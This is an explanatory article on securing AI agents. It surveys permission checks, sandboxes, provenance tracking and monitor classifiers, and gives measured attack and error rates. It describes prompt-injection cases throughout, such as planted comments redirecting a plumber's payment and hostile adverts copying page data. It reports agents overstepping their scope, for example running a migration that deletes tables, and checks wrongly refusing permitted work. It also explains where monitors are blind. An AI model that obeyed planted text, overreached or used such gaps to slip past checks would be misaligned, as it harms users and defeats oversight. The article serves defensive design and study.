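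That comparison also bears on the idea of matching the user's words to each effect. With the format fixed, Jing and colleagues ran the itemised review and a plain allow-or-block question three times each on two models. On the smaller model, the itemised review allowed more forbidden operations than the plain question in one run (six against three) and fewer in another (three against fourteen), and neither allowed any in the third. The larger model allowed none with the itemised review and at most two with the plain question. Asking for reasons may help, but a designer would have to test it on the model in use.

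A second set of 1,594 requests came from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two software engines that work out permissions from formal rules. Of the 1,215 requests used for testing, 767 were permitted and 448 were forbidden. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly refused ten requests and wrongly approved one, which let a user named Bob view a whole folder because he owned a document inside it. GPT-OSS Safeguard approved 12 forbidden requests and refused 174 permitted ones, including an employee's request to see an expense she had submitted. Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the forbidden requests.

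Requiring both of the stronger checks to agree caught the one wrong approval that Qwen3.5-27B had made alone, but it also refused 171 more lawful requests. Jing and colleagues used the engines' output as the correct answers for all 1,215 requests. Where someone has written permissions down as formal rules, running the engine makes more sense than asking a model.

The benchmark has limits that matter for household use. Jing and colleagues drafted the fifty scenarios with AI assistance, and their annotators came from security, so a doctor or a lawyer might read some policies differently. Two of the lawful contexts can also be interpreted another way. The public rule examples may have been in the models' training data. The configurations differ in their prompts and reasoning settings, so the scores do not isolate the effect of model size. In each case, the check makes one decision and is given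 the policy and evidence, whereas the household assistant may have to search a week of conversation for the account holder's permission.

### Training a model to state its permissions first

Another approach is to train the agent's own model to check permission before it acts. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts permission labels for the user, the tools and any documents in the prompt. Before it answers or calls a tool, the model has to write out which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. If a visitor with permission only to read messages asked the model to send one, it would write that sending needs a "write" permission, which the visitor lacks, so it must refuse.

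Li and colleagues trained three small models on examples in which the user's labels covered the request, did not cover it or were missing. The models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. When they had permission, they handled 94.5% to 96.1% of phone-assistant tasks correctly, within one percentage point of models trained without the permission step.

The attack tests used questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security, combined with tricks such as claims of expert approval. When the user held the wrong labels, no attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time. The smallest model did worse when the user had no labels, giving protected answers 6.5% of the time without any trick and up to 9.1% of the time with one.

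Chain-of-Authorization remains a model-based safeguard, because the model that might be deceived also writes the authorisation check. Li and colleagues found that the model's answer closely follows this check. When they inserted a false statement that permission was missing, a model that had been answering authorised requests refused all of them. An attacker would try to insert a false statement that permission had been granted.

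For tool calls, it is simpler to have ordinary software use the same labels. Once the system knows which permissions a tool needs and which ones the user holds, the software can compare the two lists without making mistakes. The training is more useful when the model answers from memory, since there is no tool call for software to intercept. The written statement could also help an investigator reconstruct why an agent acted.

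### When the requester is the problem

So far we have assumed that the person giving the instructions is entitled to give them and means no harm. If either assumption is false, clear wording does not make the action safe. A thief who has taken over the account can give an instruction as specific as "send last year's tax return to this address".

Siu and colleagues separately require that commands come from sources the system has authenticated, which excludes logged-out users. But a thief using a stolen login looks authenticated, so the system should require step-up authentication, a fresh proof of identity such as a fingerprint, for high and severe actions. An unfamiliar device or a recent change to the account's recovery address is a reason to require it sooner. A code sent to the family's mailbox would be a poor choice because the assistant, and anyone who controls it, can read that mailbox.

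A correctly identified person may also ask for something that the agent can access but they can't. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries, when the agent has access to the personnel database and the employee doesn't. An agent that complies is what security engineers call a confused deputy. If the account holder's son uses the assistant under his own name, it should have only his permissions, so that he can't use it to read his mother's payslips.

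Identity checks don't stop an account holder from committing fraud herself. She might tell the assistant to write to her neighbours as the water company and ask for their card numbers. She is who she claims to be and has authorised the message, but she has no right to authorise harm to the neighbours, so the assistant has to refuse, whoever is asking. Siu and colleagues likewise treat some objectives as ones an agent may not pursue for anyone. Their example is a genuine researcher who asks for help turning anthrax into a weapon. Developers set this boundary largely through training, so it is a model-based safeguard, and people can get around it with clever wording.

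A refusal check also can't detect motive. The kettle letter is the same whether the kettle arrived broken or the account holder dropped it, and an assistant that refused every refund letter would be useless. But if she mentions that she dropped the kettle, the assistant should decline to write that the shop sent it broken. Software can also detect that she has asked for ten refunds this month, even when each letter looks plausible.

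A user's good motive doesn't give the assistant more authority. The account holder may be worried about her sister's health, but that does not entitle the assistant to open her sister's medical records.

### What to do with a vague request

When the account holder says "tidy up my inbox", it is hard to say exactly what she has authorised. The assistant should start with the least harmful reading that would still be useful. It may search the mailbox, which is a low-risk action, and might find 340 newsletters more than a year old. Moving them to an archive folder would tidy the inbox and be easy to undo. Permanently deleting them or unsubscribing, which sends messages to outsiders, would go further than she asked.

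Next, the agent should restate the scope in terms of what will happen: "I'll move 340 newsletters to the archive. I won't delete anything or touch messages from people." Some evidence suggests that written limits also restrain the agent. Qu and colleagues ran 76 pairs of tasks in Claude Code that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with overreach from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. But these pairs came from a small, hand-picked set. In the larger benchmark, which also varied the wording and the files, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Stating the scope is still worth the small effort it takes.

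If a choice remains that could cause real harm, the assistant should ask one question about it, such as "Do you want me to delete these 340 newsletters permanently?" If it only asked "Shall I go ahead?", she could again agree without knowing the full effect. If she doesn't reply, the assistant can archive the newsletters instead of deleting them.

Asking doesn't have to make an agent less useful. OpenHands, a coding agent that stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in Qu and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive agents. It also completed slightly more of its tasks, although the figures exclude its runs that timed out. The products differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from asking. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without clarifying questions,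 unless the user's prompt or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) explicitly relies on them, so a user who wants questions should say so at the start.

The wording of the user's answer also matters. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose, so it may receive a bare "yes" without the question it answers. For the job on the computing cluster, the agent could list the user's jobs and ask which one to cancel. A reply of "cancel job 4172" would then identify both the action and its target.

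## Setting limits that the model cannot change

Once a designer knows how much harm each action could do and what the user has authorised, the system needs a way to enforce the limits. The most dependable way is to have the model propose each action and separate software decide, by fixed rules, whether it may run.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, suggest a demanding test for such limits. The designer assumes an attacker controls everything the model writes, then asks what the agent could still do. If the household assistant could still empty the card, its protection depends on the model behaving well.

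The limits work only if every route to a tool passes through the software and the agent cannot edit the rules. If the assistant's payment tool blocks payments above $500 but the mailbox contains a scanned copy of the card, the assistant can read the number and type it into a shop's page without using the payment tool.

Removing a tool is the strongest fixed limit and takes almost no upkeep. Tracking where each piece of data came from lets the agent do more, but someone has to maintain many more rules.

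### Removing tools and isolating the agent

No planted text can make an agent use a tool it doesn't have. A designer can remove tools permanently, as with the household's savings account, or for a single task. When the account holder only asks a question, the assistant can work with a login that allows it to read email but not send it.

Removing a tool achieves little if another tool can do the same job. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's chat mode, every action covered by a permission setting needed the user's approval. In agent mode, which gives the model a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and ChatGPT freely opened Gmail. Likewise, a household assistant without an email tool can still send messages through a webmail page if its browser is logged in.

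An isolated environment, or sandbox, lets the agent run programs while limiting the files and network addresses they can reach. If a planted message causes the agent to delete everything, the agent can delete only what is inside the sandbox. The sandbox protects the computer but not the accounts the agent can log in to from there. For example, ChatGPT's agent mode uses a remote browser that runs away from the user's own machine, but emails sent through it still reach real recipients.

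Sandbox settings can also do less than their names suggest. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) points out that a list of allowed domains in Claude Code blocks nothing on its own. The sandbox blocks other domains only if the developer also turns on a strict setting or the organisation imposes a lockdown. Yan's reference table of Claude Code's controls at first described another setting as restricting the agent to certain folders, when it actually gives it access to extra ones. A designer should therefore try a forbidden connection and make sure it fails.

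Access should also end when the task does. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, for a user to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but reopening an old session restored it.

### Allow rules, deny rules and caps

Rules can limit how the agent uses the tools it needs. A deny rule blocks the actions it lists and permits all others, while an allow rule permits only the actions it lists.

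Allow rules suit actions rated high or severe because forgetting an entry blocks a legitimate action instead of letting a harmful one through. If the household assistant may send attachments only to saved contacts, it will refuse to send a form to a new dentist. The account holder will soon notice, though someone then has to add the dentist. If the assistant instead has a list of forbidden addresses, nobody will notice a missing entry until a thief uses it.

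Caps limit how much or how often the agent can act, using running totals like those described earlier. The software should add each payment to the total when it approves the payment, without waiting for the bank to report it. Otherwise, two payments started at the same moment can both be approved even if together they exceed the cap, because neither is in the total yet. A cap needs little upkeep and limits the loss from any cause.

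### Permissions for one task

An agent's login often works all day and for everything the account can do, so an attacker can misuse it whenever the agent reads a planted message. A short-lived permission covers one task and then expires. For example, when a user asks the agent to renew a library book, the software could give it access to the library's site for ten minutes. If the agent read a planted message on a recipe page the next morning, the attacker couldn't use the library account because the agent's access would have expired.

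Such permissions matter even more when one agent hands work to another. The main agent should pass on only the authority that the job requires, and the second agent should be able to narrow that authority but never widen it. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 such handovers in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the second agent received the main agent's full credential, an attacker who took over that agent could perform all 8,100 actions. With narrowed permissions, the attacker could perform 1.5 on average. The principle is sound, but the size of the difference follows largely from how they built the simulation, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells agent security software.

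Developers can't assume that their tools already set these limits. Dantuluri and Sundi found none built into the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used agent frameworks. They ran an attack scenario on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. The Model Context Protocol did somewhat better because its authorisation rules tie each credential to one server, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another.

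### Tracking where data came from

An agent with a narrow permission can still send the wrong data. An assistant allowed to send one email to the school could attach the tax return. To prevent this, software can record where each piece of data came from (its provenance) and restrict where it may go.

Web browsers have long enforced a rule of this type, the same-origin policy. A page's origin is the combination of the protocol in its address (such as https), the host name and the port number. A program on one page cannot read data from a page with a different origin, so a shop's page can't read a bank's page in the next tab. An AI agent can get around the rule by reading the bank's page, keeping the balance in its prompt and typing it into the shop's page. The browser may not distinguish this from a person copying text.

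Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) restore the same-origin check with SOPGuard, a system they built into an open-source browser and describe in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with that page's origin. Any text the model produces from the data inherits the label. Before the agent writes to another page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it asks the user whether to proceed.

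In Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, SOPGuard reduced unauthorised transfers to zero and made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer. They found no statistically significant drop in completed tasks, but that doesn't rule one out. Any transfer the user approves counts as authorised, so the result doesn't cover people who approve without reading.

Such people may be common, because ordinary tasks often move data between sites. Copying a recipe's ingredients to a grocer's page would trigger a question, and so might buying from a shop whose checkout has a different host name. The policy treats even "example.com" and "www.example.com" as different origins.

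### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's browser uses the same idea but decides in advance which sites a task may involve. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design called Agent Origin Sets. For a request to buy the ingredients of a recipe, it would work as follows:

1. The planning model proposes the sites it needs, such as the recipe site and a grocer.
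2. A gate, which receives no untrusted web content, decides which of these sites are relevant to the task.
3. Each accepted site goes into one of two sets. The agent can only read sites in the read-only set, such as the recipe site. It can also click and type on sites in the read-writable set, such as the grocer's.
4. The browser withholds everything else from the model, including adverts from other sites embedded in the recipe page.
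5. If the agent later wants to open a new site, a variant of Chrome's critic (a second model that vets actions) checks its relevance before Chrome adds it. The same check applies when a page moves to a new site by itself.
6. If the model wrote the address, a fixed rule allows only known, public addresses. This guards against the leak through web addresses described earlier.

Ordinary software enforces the boundary, but a model helps decide what goes inside it. If the gate wrongly accepts a site, the browser will let the agent use it. The sets also allow data to move between accepted sites. If a task requires the assistant to read the family's email and post on a neighbourhood forum, an attacker could still use a forum comment to ask for the contents of an email. The theft is harder, though, because the attacker can no longer send the data to any site they choose.

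Parker says the first release tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not yet enforce the separate limit on reading. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described Chrome as restricting agents to relevant sites, but didn't mention a read-only set.

### How seven agentic browsers differ

Other companies have drawn these boundaries in quite different places. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). They built test pages and recorded what each agent read and did, testing ChatGPT Atlas both with and without its agent mode.

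| Browser | Reads another site's content embedded in the page | Reads another site's tab | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
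| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

An agent that both reads embedded content and types into pages gives an attacker a way to steal data. A hostile advert could contain instructions to copy the surrounding page into the advert's own form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this kind of theft on Atlas in agent mode. Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the same combination of abilities but refused simple instructions planted in a page, so their protection depended on the model continuing to refuse.

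The comparison is better evidence about design than about how often attacks succeed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to develop sophisticated prompt injections, and their simple test asked the agent to do whatever the page said. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The products may also have changed since then.

Firefox's agent has strict limits that also make it less useful. It receives a page's text, without embedded content, only when the user clicks a button to summarise the page. An instruction hidden in the page might distort the summary, but the agent cannot act on the web, which also means it cannot order the dishwasher tablets. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to be especially careful with Claude for Chrome, which can insert its own programs into pages.

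### AgentCap: a signed permission for each call

AgentCap combines a short-lived permission with a check on where the details of the call came from. Suppose the account holder asks the assistant to pay the plumber's $140 bill. The assistant opens the plumber's web page, where an attacker has posted a comment saying the firm's bank details have changed. The model proposes sending $140 to the attacker's account, with paying a bill as the declared purpose.

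In the design that Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe, a policy engine has to approve the call before the payment tool receives it. The engine runs seven checks, and one failure is enough to block the call:

- The agent is not in quarantine after earlier suspicious behaviour.
- The tool appears in the policy's catalogue.
- The policy permits the declared purpose for that tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
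- The agent already holds permission for any step that must come first, such as checking the balance.
- The new permission would not form a forbidden combination with others from the same session.
- Sensitive details of the call come from an acceptable source.

The plumber's payment passes the purpose check because the policy permits paying bills. That check is weak by itself, since the model supplies the purpose and an attacker who controls the model can make it supply one that passes. But the policy also marks the recipient as a sensitive detail. The software has recorded where each value came from, and the engine blocks the payment because the attacker's account number appears only in the untrusted page.

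The policy would allow the payment if the account number were in the account holder's request or in a field marked as trusted, such as a list of saved payees. It would also block a payment to an honest plumber whose number appears only on his invoice, until the account holder saved him as a payee. That extra step seems reasonable when money is going to a new account.

When a call passes, the engine issues a signed permission that lists the agent, action, resource, session and declared purpose, along with an expiry time and a limit on uses. In the sample banking policy, a payment permission lasts 30 seconds and works once. A separate gateway checks the signature and the limits just before the tool runs. The signed fields do not include the recipient or the amount, so AgentCap relies on its own trusted software to send the same payment that the engine checked. A designer could include both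 in the signed fields, as a payment mandate can.

Small changes to the trust score's settings can have large effects. The score starts at 0.8, and each denial or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.274 and put the agent in quarantine. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments. With these settings, one mistaken denial would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could make payments again.

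Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054). They used an older model, GPT-4o, and a newer one, GPT-5.4.

| Test and model | Attack success rate, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
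| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some legitimate calls lacked a required earlier step or used a detail that no trusted source supported.

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o changed a detail that the policy had not marked as sensitive, and others came through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The policy has to be complete in both respects. A third group aimed only to make the agent write something false to the user, which no check on tool calls can stop.

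A smaller test measured what these checks add by comparing AgentCap with a version that had only expiry times and a call limit. In a scenario with three malicious calls, AgentCap blocked all three and let the intended work finish. The other version allowed eight calls before reaching its limit.

The zeros do not show that AgentCap stops every attack. Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, and they took the attacks from existing collections, so nobody was searching for an unlabelled field in this policy. Although they froze the policies before the runs, they had written them by hand from the tool descriptions and the test tasks. A designer at home or in a company doesn't have a list of everything the user will ask for.

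### From CaMeL and Progent to ActGov

Researchers often compare later systems with CaMeL and Progent, both from 2025. CaMeL gives different jobs to separate models, plans the task from trusted input and restricts where untrusted data can go. If the plan is to read the plumber's invoice and pay a saved payee, text in the invoice can't add a step. But if the account holder says "do whatever the school's letter asks", the plan depends on the letter. CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic.

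Progent adds rules to an ordinary agent that limit which tools it may call and with what arguments. A model can write these rules for each task. In Suresh and Gao's comparison on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents under Progent completed 68.04% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 78.35% under AgentCap. The generated rules often permitted only the arguments that the model had predicted from the request, so they blocked legitimate calls with other arguments.

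*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also has a model write the rules, but checks them more thoroughly before they are used. The model drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools, records of harmless tasks and examples of successful attacks. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, then looks for a situation in which the rules would allow something that a stated safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. If it proves that none exists, an administrator reviews the rules and the system freezes them.

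This search is possible because ActGov reduces each situation to a short record with a fixed set of possible values. One field might hold whether the tool sends data outside, and another whether a detail came from an untrusted source. The halting-problem argument described earlier doesn't apply, because the solver examines a finite list of situations and never has to predict what the agent will do.

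The proof does not cover how the record is made. Software can fill in some entries directly, but a model has to read the text to fill in others. If that model records an attacker's account number as coming from the user, the rules can work correctly and still allow the payment.

Zhang and colleagues compared the systems on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder test in which legitimate tasks often depend on instructions the agent finds while working. With the model DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, ActGov reduced attack success from 8.6% to 0.7%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 76.7% to 60%. Progent completed 21.7% of these tasks, and CaMeL completed none. Zhang and colleagues adapted CaMeL for the test themselves, so its score may partly reflect their version. On AgentDojo with the same model, Progent completed 81.6% of tasks and ActGov completed 75.5%,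 but 0.8% of attacks succeeded against Progent and none succeeded against ActGov.

ActGov's rules worked much less well on tasks other than those used to develop them. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. Even the 60% figure may overstate how well the rules work, because the researchers split the task-attack pairs between development and testing, so the same user task could appear in both.

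The choice of model to write the rules also affects how many tasks the agent completes. When three different models wrote rules without human review and with less development material, attack success stayed at or below 0.7% for all of them, but task completion ranged from 28.3% to 53.3%. A designer could barely tell usable rules from rules that block most of the work by looking only at attack success.

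### What fixed limits cost

Rules need maintenance because tools and users change. When a new tool arrives, someone has to decide which of its details are sensitive and which of its outputs to trust. Rules can also conflict. When Suresh and Gao analysed their own policy for a customer-service agent, they found that the agent could never delete a customer's record, because one rule required an earlier permission that another rule forbade the agent to hold at the same time.

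Designers have found it hard to make strict rules easy to use. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. None combined little effort for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement. Only six clearly let the user change or withdraw a permission later.

Many security instructions also depend on meaning. Yan studied 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers write standing instructions for Claude Code, to find out how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce with its built-in controls. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command. The built-in controls cannot enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they match commands and locations but do not read the contents of a change.

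Yan had a language model classify 4,661 sentences and lines from the files. The model marked 870 as security rules and found a matching control for 144 of them, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 items and settled their disagreements. Their labels showed that only 35% of the model's matches were real and that it had missed about a third of the security rules.

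Both errors need correcting. If 35% of the 144 matches are real, about 50 remain. About 89% of the 870 supposed security rules were genuine, but these were only 67% of all the real security rules, which implies a total of roughly 1,160. Fifty out of 1,160 is a little over 4%. Yan's estimate is 4.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 6.7%. Including controls that cover only part of a rule raises the estimate to 14.3%.

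Yan's 4.4% figure excludes any control that requires extra code, such as a scanner that searches files for passwords before they leave the computer, so software might still be able to enforce some of the other rules. The study also found candidate rules by searching for words such as "must" and "never", a method that caught only about two-thirds of the security rules in a check of 50 complete files. Still, most of the developers' rules had no ready-made control to enforce them, and the developers could not tell this from the file.

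The rules that failed to match often contained a condition. For example, a control can block every attempt to publish a program, but it can't allow publishing only when the team is ready for a release. Other rules depended on a file's contents or on events the software could not observe.

The same difficulty arises if the account holder writes "never send private documents to strangers". The designer can turn "strangers" into a fixed rule by allowing attachments only to saved contacts. There is no equally simple rule for "private", because a school letter may contain only a lunch menu or describe a child's illness. The software could block every attachment to a new address, or a second model could read the letter first.

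## Using a second model to check what the agent reads and does

A second model could read the school's letter and judge whether it is private, which a fixed rule cannot do. Designers place such checks at two points in the agent's loop. A content check looks for planted instructions in the page, file or message that a tool returns. An action check examines a proposed tool call before software carries it out.

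Suppose the household assistant opens a recipe page with a comment containing an instruction to email the latest bank statement to a stranger. A content check can flag the comment even if the assistant would have ignored it. An action check applies only once the assistant proposes the email, but it can then block the email whatever caused it.

A content check therefore helps against prompt injection and little else. If the assistant deletes the wrong folder by mistake or through overeagerness, the content check misses it because there is no planted text to find. An action check covers those cases too, but it can't stop planted text from distorting a written answer, because the assistant makes no tool call to check when it writes one.

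A model trained to check what an agent reads can fail badly at checking what the agent does. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a security system for agents, tested the system on 50 harmless actions, such as installing software and sending email. The system blocked 18 of them when a classifier trained to recognise the wording of prompt injections examined every type of action. The classifier caused 14 of these blocks by labelling ordinary file changes, emails and web requests as injections, each time with a confidence of 1.00. The system blocked none of the 50 when it sent the types of action prone to this error to a model that considers context.

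### The checks in Chrome and Claude Code

Chrome checks both what the agent reads and what it does. While the agent is active, a classifier examines every page for prompt injection. It runs in parallel with the planner, the model that chooses the next action, so the planner may already have read the planted text by the time the classifier flags it. Chrome then blocks actions based on that text. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot flag everything.

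The action check is a separate model called the User Alignment Critic. After the planner proposes an action, the critic receives a short description of the action, but no unfiltered web content, and decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If the user wants a T-shirt, the critic should approve adding one to the basket and veto opening her bank's site. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and tries another plan. If it fails repeatedly, the planner can return control to the user.

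An action can serve the user's goal without being authorised, so a designer who copies the critic would still need a separate check on details such as the card and the recipient.

Claude Code's content check is a probe that scans tool results before they enter the agent's prompt. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to distrust the text and return to what the user asked for. The agent still receives the suspicious text, so a false alarm does little harm, but a deceived agent can ignore the warning.

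| Check | What it receives | What follows an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's page classifier | The page | Chrome prevents actions based on the planted text |
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | The user's goal and a description of the proposed action | Chrome vetoes the action and the planner tries again |
| Claude Code's probe | The tool result | The agent receives the result with a warning |
| Claude Code's action classifier | The user's messages, her standing instructions and the agent's tool calls | Claude Code blocks the call and gives the agent a reason |

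Anthropic argues that the two checks reinforce each other, because an attacker has to get past the probe and then cause a tool call that the classifier accepts. That is plausible, but neither Anthropic nor Parker gives an error rate for the content check alone, so a designer can't calculate how much protection it adds.

When one agent passes work to another, Claude Code also checks the work once the second agent returns it. That agent may have read a planted message while working, so the classifier reviews everything it did. If the classifier finds a problem, the first agent still receives the results, with a warning at the top.

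### What the action classifier does not receive

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tool results from the record that the action classifier receives. The explanations could mislead the classifier, because an agent trying to delete a branch may claim that the user approved this earlier. Tool results are removed because hostile text enters through them.

The classifier can often judge a call without the agent's explanations or the tool results. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it should still block the call because the user did not ask to send passwords to an outside address. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when it also received the explanations and tool results. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read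 and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision.

Some untrusted text can still reach the second model. When the household assistant is about to send an email, the tool call includes the email's text, which might quote the planted comment. Claude Code's classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions. If a programmer downloads a stranger's project, the stranger may have written that file.

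The main loss is information about where a value came from. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. The same problem would arise with the plumber's bill, since the attacker's account number looks much like the real one.

Software that tracks the origin of data, as AgentCap does, can supply the missing fact without passing on the page. In Claude Code, Anthropic now lets developers attach such a fact to a tool result as a note, and the classifier reads the note as information from the application. For a household payment, the note could state whether the account number matches a saved payee.

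If a user says "don't push" (meaning don't upload the code), the classifier treats this as a reason to block a push, even where the default rules would allow it. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, and the instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. A limit that needs to last is better written as a deny rule.

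### Two stages and their error rates

Claude Code's action classifier works in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs; otherwise, the second stage examines the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the rest.

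In March 2026, Anthropic published the error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only the calls that the first stage stopped, and it can release them. It can therefore only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Per 10,000 harmless calls, false alarms fall from 850 to 40. Among the 1,000 leaks, misses rise from 18 to 57.

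Forty false alarms in 10,000 calls are still noticeable in long sessions. If errors were independent, an agent making 200 harmless calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms can outnumber correct blocks when dangerous calls are rare. Suppose 10 calls in 10,000 are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would block about eight of them and 40 harmless calls, so five of every six blocks would be mistakes. This is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a mistaken block.

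The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. It is based on nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected cases in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it.

Anthropic says a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. All these figures come from Anthropic, which develops the product, and describe a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, so the March figures may be too high or too low for the current version.

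### Hardening the classifier with Apollo Research

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to find attacks that the classifier missed. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, safety threats and many other kinds of failure. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and held back another for a second test.

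Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether the project contains unsaved work. Before a command that could discard changes, Claude Code now runs a status check itself and passes the result to the classifier. Adding facts worked better than earlier attempts to fix misread consent by rewording the classifier's instructions.

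On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across these and the attacks Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss nearly 8% of them.

The 7% and the earlier 17% come from different tests, so they don't show that the classifier became more than twice as good at stopping overeager agents. Anthropic also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. Its announcement gives no corresponding false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the hardened classifier blocks more harmless work.

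### When the command does not reveal the effect

More facts about the project do not help if the harm is inside a program that the command starts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to run a database migration with the command "make migrate". The command is exactly what the user requested, but the project's migration program also deletes three tables. In the paper's test, Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command.

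Their alternative, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It copies the state of the agent's isolated environment, turns off the network and runs the command. Software records the effects and condenses them into a short report for a second model. The changes stay if the model approves them; otherwise, the software restores the earlier state and gives the agent the model's reason. In the migration example, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the safe part of the migration.

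Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request starts a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so any block on a twin is a false alarm. They tried several kinds of evidence with the same checking model, giving it the full conversation each time:

| Evidence in addition to the conversation | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
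|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The model's own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the model could reduce harm only by also blocking most of the safe twins. A designer who makes the check stricter in response to such misses would get the same result.

The researchers also ran Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, with the same agent and the same checking model. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 coding tasks with a wider range of harms, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The SABER result is the better guide to ordinary coding, because the researchers designed the other tasks to hide harm from checks that read only text. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier in auto mode, so the rates do not describe the product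 as Anthropic supplies it.

During a trial run, a malicious program could detect the isolated environment and behave well until later. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to Caper. Trial runs are also unsuitable for emails and payments, because software cannot undo anything that leaves the environment.

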